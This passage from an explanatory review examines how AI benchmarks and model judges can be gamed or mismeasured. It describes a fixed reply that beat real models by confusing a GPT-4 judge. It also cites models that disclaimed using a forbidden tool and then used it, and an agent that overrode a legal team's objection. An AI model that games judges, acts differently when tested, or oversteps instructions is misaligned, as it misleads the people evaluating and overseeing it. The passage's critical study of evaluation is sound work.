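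The paper contrasts these results with an accuracy of 81.8% for reward models that write out their reasoning before they choose, but that figure is the English result of one model, RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B. The three such models averaged about 65% across both languages, and one scored 50.3% in Chinese. Reasoning did not ensure high accuracy among the judges either, since o3 also reasons before it answers.

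The benchmark may make the failures look somewhat worse than they are. Some genres contain very few pairs. The English percentages for scriptwriting mostly correspond to 23 pairs, so a judge's score of 17.4% means 4 correct choices. Ying and colleagues also do not report how often another trained reader would agree with the annotators. If that figure were 75%, a judge scoring 68.7% would be doing quite well.

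### Ratings of equally good answers

For the Hivemind study, Jiang and colleagues also collected human judgements of answers to 50 of its open-ended prompts. For each prompt, people rated 15 answers from 1 to 5 and compared 10 pairs of answers. Each answer and each pair got 25 independent judgements, for a total of 18,750 ratings and 12,500 comparisons. Most preference datasets have only a few judgements per item, too few to distinguish a mediocre answer from one that people either love or hate.

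Jiang and colleagues correlated average human ratings with three kinds of automatic score: the outputs of six reward models, grades from model judges, and the probability that each of 56 language models assigned to an answer. The correlations were weaker among answers with similar human ratings and among answers that people disagreed about. They conclude that automatic scorers are poorly calibrated for both kinds of answer.

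Much of this drop would occur with any imperfect scorer. A correlation measures how well scores follow differences in quality, so it shrinks when those differences do. Height predicts success at basketball much better among all adults than among professional players, for example. If the spread of human ratings shrinks to a fraction u of its original size, a correlation of r should become approximately

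r′ = u × r / √(1 − r² + u² × r²)

In their strictest selection, Jiang and colleagues discarded answers with unusually high or low ratings, keeping 598 of 750. If the average ratings roughly follow a bell curve, removing the other 152 from the two ends reduces the spread to about 66% of its original size. The last column shows the correlation the formula then predicts.

| Scorer | All 750 answers | The 598 with similar ratings | Predicted from the smaller spread |
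|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B reward model | 0.462 | 0.351 | 0.32 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 0.434 | 0.277 | 0.30 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, probability | 0.400 | 0.298 | 0.28 |
| INF-ORM 70B reward model | 0.399 | 0.266 | 0.28 |
| Skywork 27B reward model (v0.2) | 0.386 | 0.239 | 0.27 |

Two of the five correlations were higher than predicted and three were slightly lower. The smaller spread is therefore enough to explain nearly all of the drop for these scorers, without assuming that they find equally good answers especially hard to judge. The prediction is rough because the real ratings may not follow a bell curve.

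The results for disputed answers have a similar problem. An answer with an average rating near 5 cannot have divided people much, so selecting disputed answers also removes the best and the worst. The samples are small too. For Llama 3.2 3B, the correlation was 0.365 on all answers, 0.184 on the 123 most disputed and 0.062 on the 105 most disputed. Removing 18 answers changed the correlation too much for it to support a firm conclusion.

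In these data, automatic scores correlate only weakly with human ratings of open-ended answers, even across the full range of quality. This does not show that scorers prefer common answers, because the analysis does not measure how common an answer is, and a scorer that favoured rare answers could produce the same weak correlations.

Researchers could use the same project's data to test properly whether scorers favour more common ideas. The team generated thousands of answers to each of these prompts, so researchers could count how common the idea in each rated answer is, then compare scores within pairs that people rated equally. With 25 ratings per answer, the matching on quality would be unusually reliable.

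### One reply to every question

The most extreme generic answer is a single reply to every question, and such a reply has beaten real models on benchmarks scored by a model judge. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) submitted a program that returned the same text whatever the question. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares answers to 805 requests with those of a GPT-4 model, its length-adjusted win rate was 86.5%, compared with 57.5% for the best verified real model. The fixed reply also did about as well as the best real model on Arena-Hard-Auto and better on MT-Bench.

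The reply won by confusing the judge about which texts it was supposed to compare, so the result shows a security weakness rather than a preference for generic content. Zheng and colleagues also tried ordinary fixed replies that praised their own accuracy and clarity, and these won less than 1% of comparisons. The benchmark's length adjustment, meant to make scores fairer, raised the cheating reply's win rate above the unadjusted 76.9% because the reply was short.

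The judge in those tests was a GPT-4 model from November 2023, and studies in 2026 use judges several generations newer. The researchers had also tuned their strongest reply against that judge, so the 2024 scores cannot show how vulnerable a current benchmark is. The benchmark's operators can test this by entering fixed replies, including ones designed to confuse the judge, and checking that they lose.

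## How benchmarks can reward the expected answer

The fixed replies beat real models by confusing the judge. A system can also score well without a trick if it can tell which answer a benchmark's designers expect. Often this is the knowledge they want to measure, since anyone who knows what answer a geography teacher expects for the capital of Australia knows the capital. But knowing the expected answer to "Do you ever lie?" doesn't show that a system is honest.

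### From a trait to a score

Suppose researchers want to know whether AI agents own up to mistakes. They get from this trait to a score in four steps:

1. They choose a behaviour that represents the trait, such as telling the user about a wrongly deleted file.
2. They write an item: "You have deleted the wrong file and nobody has noticed. What do you do?"
3. They settle on the expected answer, "Tell the user."
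4. They choose a scoring rule, such as one point for each expected answer.

The problem starts at the second step, because the model is asked to describe the behaviour rather than given a file to delete. The expected answer is easy to guess, and a model that guesses it gets full credit.

Suppose the whole questionnaire has 50 questions with two options each. In 40 of them, the safer-sounding option earns the point. In the other ten it doesn't, for example because a request sounds dangerous but is harmless. A system that always picks the safer-sounding option scores 80%. This is the expected-answer baseline, and it shows how much of the range remains for telling systems apart:

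share of the remaining range = (score − baseline) / (100% − baseline)

A model that scores 90% has covered half the range between an 80% baseline and a perfect score, since (90 − 80) / (100 − 80) = 0.5. If the baseline were coin flips, which would score 50%, the same model would appear to have covered 80% of the range.

A score of 90% on a benchmark of 40 easy and ten hard questions doesn't establish how well a model handles the hard ones. If the model got all the easy questions right, it got five of the hard ones right, and the 95% confidence interval for that result runs from about 19% to 81%. It could also have got every hard question right and missed five easy ones, so researchers should report the two groups separately. Even a perfect score would show only that the model can identify what it should do. In Blandfort and Pawar's study, most of the models whose answers ruled out ever using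 a forbidden tool did use it.

Questionnaires seem to predict people's moral judgements better than they predict language models'. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence* reports that answers to a moral questionnaire explained 17 to 38% of the variation in people's judgements of concrete cases, but only 1 to 10% of the variation in judgements by models from around 2024.

Researchers could easily measure the baseline by asking a model to guess which option the answer key marks as correct, or by showing it the options without the question. If it still scores 80% without the questions, they contribute little to the score.

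### Familiar questions in new words

A model may also give the expected answer because the question was in its training data. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) looked for this in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, using about 100 questions from MMLU, a public multiple-choice test of 57 subjects. They had GPT-4o write a paraphrase of each question and an indirect version, which describes the key people or things instead of naming them. For example, "George Washington" might become "the general who was the first US president". Six models then answered the original questions and both rewritten versions.

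| Model | Original | Paraphrase | Indirect version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58.8% | 67.7% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 52.9% | 46.9% | 49.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 29.2% | 33.3% | 26.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 67.7% | 57.3% | 61.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 77.1% | 63.5% | 62.5% |
| Qwen3 235B | 83.3% | 69.8% | 68.8% |
| Average | 61.5% | 56.4% | 54.5% |

A model that relied purely on reasoning could still show a drop, contrary to what Reddy M and Karmakar argue, because working out who the general was adds a step. This makes the indirect question harder even for someone who has never seen the original. GPT-4o may also have introduced mistakes or ambiguities, and the paper describes no human check of the new versions. A better test would also apply the same rewording to questions the models can't have seen. Only the extra drop on the familiar questions would be evidence of memorised wording.

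DeepSeek-R1 scored oddly low, close to the 25% expected from guessing, possibly because the scoring program misread its answers. Scores on the original questions average 61.5% across models but 66.0% across subjects, so the drop for the indirect versions is either 7.0 or 11.5 points. Law and ethics had the largest drops, 19.8 points each, but there were only about 17 questions per subject. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

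Reddy M and Karmakar also tested for memorisation directly, by hiding a word or a wrong answer option in each of 513 MMLU questions and asking the models to restore it. On average, they flagged 72.5% of the questions as memorised. Their baseline was random guessing, which would almost never succeed, but most readers could fill the gap in "Which planet is ___ to the Sun?" without having seen the question before. The test therefore needs its own expected-answer baseline, such as the success rate on newly written questions.

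In *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) slightly reworded 30 published moral scenarios and found that models' ratings became less similar to human ratings, by an amount that varied between models. A close match on the published scenarios is therefore poor evidence that a model can stand in for human participants on new ones.

### Rules that make the familiar answer wrong

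On most standard benchmarks, the answer that looks most likely is usually also the right one, so a high score doesn't show whether a model worked out the right answer or just gave the likely one. Tests in constructed languages can separate the two. For example, an invented language might form plurals by dropping the last letter of the singular noun and put the verb at the end of the sentence. "The dogs chase a cat" then becomes "The do a cat chase", and a model that produces ordinary English gets no credit.

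In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) used such rules to test the claim that models only recombine common patterns of words. They described the rules in plain English, without sample sentences that a model could copy. One group of tasks asked for translations into a fictional language. Another checked whether models used a rule only when told to, not just because the prompt mentioned it. The researchers collected 50 outputs for each rule from each of five model set-ups, including a base model, and mostly varied the prompt's wording between runs.

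At least one set-up clearly followed each rule, and most set-ups followed most of the rules. Some translations matched the answer key exactly. A system that knew only which text usually comes next should fail these tasks, so the results are good evidence that models can do more than that. But familiar text still strongly influenced the answers, and performance varied a lot between models.

*Creating ConLangs to Probe the Metalinguistic Grammatical Knowledge of LLMs* (Taguchi and Sproat, 2025) had models build constructed languages to given specifications. The models handled grammatical patterns that are common across the world's languages better than rare ones. This suggests that familiarity helps, though the rare patterns might just be more complicated. Either way, a benchmark that contains only common patterns would probably overstate how well a model can apply an arbitrary rule.

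### Preferences that don't change effort

Models can give consistent answers about what they value without acting on them. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) asked seven models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in one country or another. They used each model's choices to rank the outcomes, and the rankings correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices not used to build them, which makes the preferences coherent by the usual standard.

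The researchers then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, technical incident reports and translations from Chinese. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a stated outcome if the model's text won. That outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking in one version and from the bottom third in the other. Three model judges compared the two texts without being told which outcome each was written for.

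| Difference between the two prompts | Wins for the side expected to be better | Model–task combinations with a clear effect |
|---|---|---|
| A preferred outcome or a dispreferred one | 51.2% | 0 of 28 |
| An appeal for effort or none | 76.8% | 25 of 28 |
| "World-class" writer or "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 10 of 28 |

The confidence interval for preferred outcomes runs from 48.7% to 53.6%, so any effect on quality is small. The results with the appeal for effort show that the models had room to improve and that the judges could detect a difference, although the judges may partly have been responding to length. Incident reports written with the appeal were about 66 words longer, and the judges tended to favour longer texts.

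The models' choices may only have been plausible answers to a question about values. But a conscientious human translator might also work equally hard whichever charity benefits. The models didn't ignore consequences altogether, since texts written for a harmful cause won only 40.5% of comparisons against texts written for no cause. Zhou and Ackerman cite a study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences matched the advice they gave about donations and the requests they refused. A test of stated preferences may therefore predict other choices and recommendations, but it doesn't show what a model will work harder for.

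### Right answers for the right reasons

Benchmarks on moral questions are especially likely to reward the expected answer, because that answer is usually whatever most people say. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers on models' ethical competence and found that most test whether a model agrees with human judgements of carefully chosen scenarios.

In a 2026 paper in *Nature*, Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and colleagues distinguish moral performance, which means giving acceptable answers, from moral competence, which means giving them because of the considerations that matter morally. They call the main obstacle the facsimile problem: a model may reproduce the look of moral reasoning without doing any. As UAB Reporter (2026) explains, they propose three kinds of test:

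- New cases that models cannot have seen, written so that the obvious answer is wrong.
- The same case in different wording and formats, because models have given opposite answers to one question depending on whether it was multiple-choice or open-ended.
- Cases in which one detail changes. Learning that a lie protects a surprise party should affect the answer, but learning that somebody told it on a Tuesday should not.

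Other researchers have proposed tests that make a good response harder to sustain. Mao, Reinecke and colleagues (2023), in *Doing the right thing for the right reason*, measured whether an artificial agent keeps behaving morally as it has to give up more to do so. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) uses critical questions to challenge each step of a model's argument, on the theory that an imitation of reasoning should fail under them.

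Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, tested nine models in three simulated jobs. In one, an agent detects a chemical leak but has instructions to wait for legal review. Each situation had five wordings and five levels of stakes, and the researchers scored four properties. The last column of the table shows the scores of an imaginary agent that always waits for a person.

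| Property | What it requires | Agent that always waits |
|---|---|---|
| Stability | New wording doesn't change the decision | 1 |
| Monotonicity | Decisions don't swing back and forth as the stakes rise | 1 |
| Decisiveness | The agent doesn't choose each option about half the time | 1 |
| Pareto viability | The agent takes the better option when everyone involved wants it and the authorities allow it | 0 |

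The imaginary agent scores zero on the last property because it follows a fixed habit, while the clear-cut cases favour action half the time and restraint the other half. If c is the share of these cases that an agent gets right, its score is 2c − 1, which is the formula for the remaining range with a baseline of 50%. The overall score is the geometric mean of the four property scores, so the agent also gets zero overall.

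The real models averaged between 0.53 and 0.75. For eight of the nine, rewording alone could change how often they chose an option by more than 50 percentage points, and the largest change for Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 99 points. When working for a financial service, the same model favoured openness so strongly that it sometimes insisted on giving a customer details from internal documents after the legal team had said they contained errors.

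Libert and colleagues suggest that alignment, the effort to make AI follow human values, cannot yet meaningfully apply to such agents. Three scenarios are too few to support that conclusion. Both options were also defensible in the cases used to test wording, and the study had no human participants to show how much people's decisions would change with the wording. A perfect score would not show that an agent had good reasons either, since it could earn one by waiting unless someone in authority clearly told it to act.

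Asking models to explain their answers doesn't solve the problem, because the explanations can also be what a reader expects. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) placed the explanations of 13 models on a six-stage scale of moral reasoning from developmental psychology. The explanations clustered in the top two stages, whereas most adults reason at the fourth. Some models gave these higher-stage explanations for lower-stage choices.

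Detailed marking schemes help, but generic answers can still meet some of the criteria. *MoReBench* (Handoko, Siegel and Lee, 2026) introduces a benchmark of the same name that tests reasoning as well as outcomes. *How LLMs Reason About Morality (Not Like You)* reports that models averaged 77.5% on avoiding harmful recommendations but only 41.5% on weighing competing considerations. A reply that recommended nothing would avoid every harmful recommendation, so the second score is a better measure of reasoning.

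Including irrelevant details in a benchmark makes it harder in a useful way, because models must work out which details matter. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) criticise tests that point out the morally important features in advance. Models beat people without ethics training on such cases, but several did worse when they had to find those features among irrelevant details.

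A low score can also be misleading. RIET Lab tested whether twelve leading models could apply a moral principle to a case, then traced much of their poor performance to the required output format and how the task was framed.

### Construct validity

Psychologists face the same difficulty when they use surveys to measure personality. A measurement has construct validity if it reflects the trait or ability (the construct) it is supposed to measure. *BenchBrowser* (Diddee, Yauney and colleagues, 2026) focuses on two ways a benchmark can fall short of this. A benchmark lacks content validity if it leaves out much of the construct, as when a programming test consists almost entirely of Python. It lacks convergent validity if other tests of the same construct rank models differently. In one comparison, models that ranked highest on multiple-choice questions about Hinduism ranked near the bottom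 when asked to complete a passage on the subject.

With enough benchmarks, researchers can estimate the abilities behind the scores. Psychologists do this with latent factor models, which explain why people who do well on one test tend to do well on certain others. When researchers apply these models to language models, they tend to find one dominant factor that mostly reflects size. For example, if larger models are better at both arithmetic and tact, the two scores will rise together even when the skills have nothing else in common, and the analysis may attribute both to a single ability.

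Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, corrects for this with a "structured capabilities model". In outline, it has two layers:

capability = effect of model size + whatever size does not explain

benchmark score = weighted combination of capabilities + measurement error

The first layer comes from scaling laws, which predict performance from model size but usually ignore measurement error. The second comes from latent factor models, which account for that error but leave out size. Kearns fitted the combined model to results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard. The combined model described the scores more simply than a latent factor model did, without the dominant size factor, and predicted results on unfamiliar benchmarks better than scaling laws did.

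This helps with noise and with the effect of size, but it may not reveal skill at giving the expected answer. That skill would raise scores on many questionnaires at once, including new ones written in the same style, just as a real capability would. To separate the two, the data must include items on which the expected answer is wrong, or records of what the models actually did.

### Where a conventional answer earns nothing

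Some benchmarks check the result itself. HumanEval, for example, runs model-written programs against a set of tests, and a program gets credit only for passing them, however much or little it looks like the standard solution. Likewise, a proof checker accepts a proof only if every step follows. On such benchmarks, the expected-answer baseline is close to zero, so a score of 90% needs almost no correction.

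The criticism therefore reaches some benchmarks much more than others:

| What the benchmark scores | What a system gains by knowing only the expected answer |
|---|---|
| Questionnaire answers about its own values or behaviour | Potentially the whole score |
| Agreement with people about moral cases | Potentially the whole score, whatever its reasons |
| Open-ended answers that a judge marks | Credit for any criterion that a generic answer meets |
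| Answers to public knowledge questions | Credit for memorised questions, though on new ones this is mostly the knowledge itself |
| An agent's actions in a simulation | Little, unless it recognises the test and acts accordingly |
| Programs that must run, or proofs that must check | Almost nothing, unless it has memorised a solution |

Checking the result also has limits. A memorised program passes the same tests as an original one, and a faulty program passes if the tests miss the fault. A proof checker confirms that a proof establishes a given formal statement, but someone still has to check that the statement matches the original problem.
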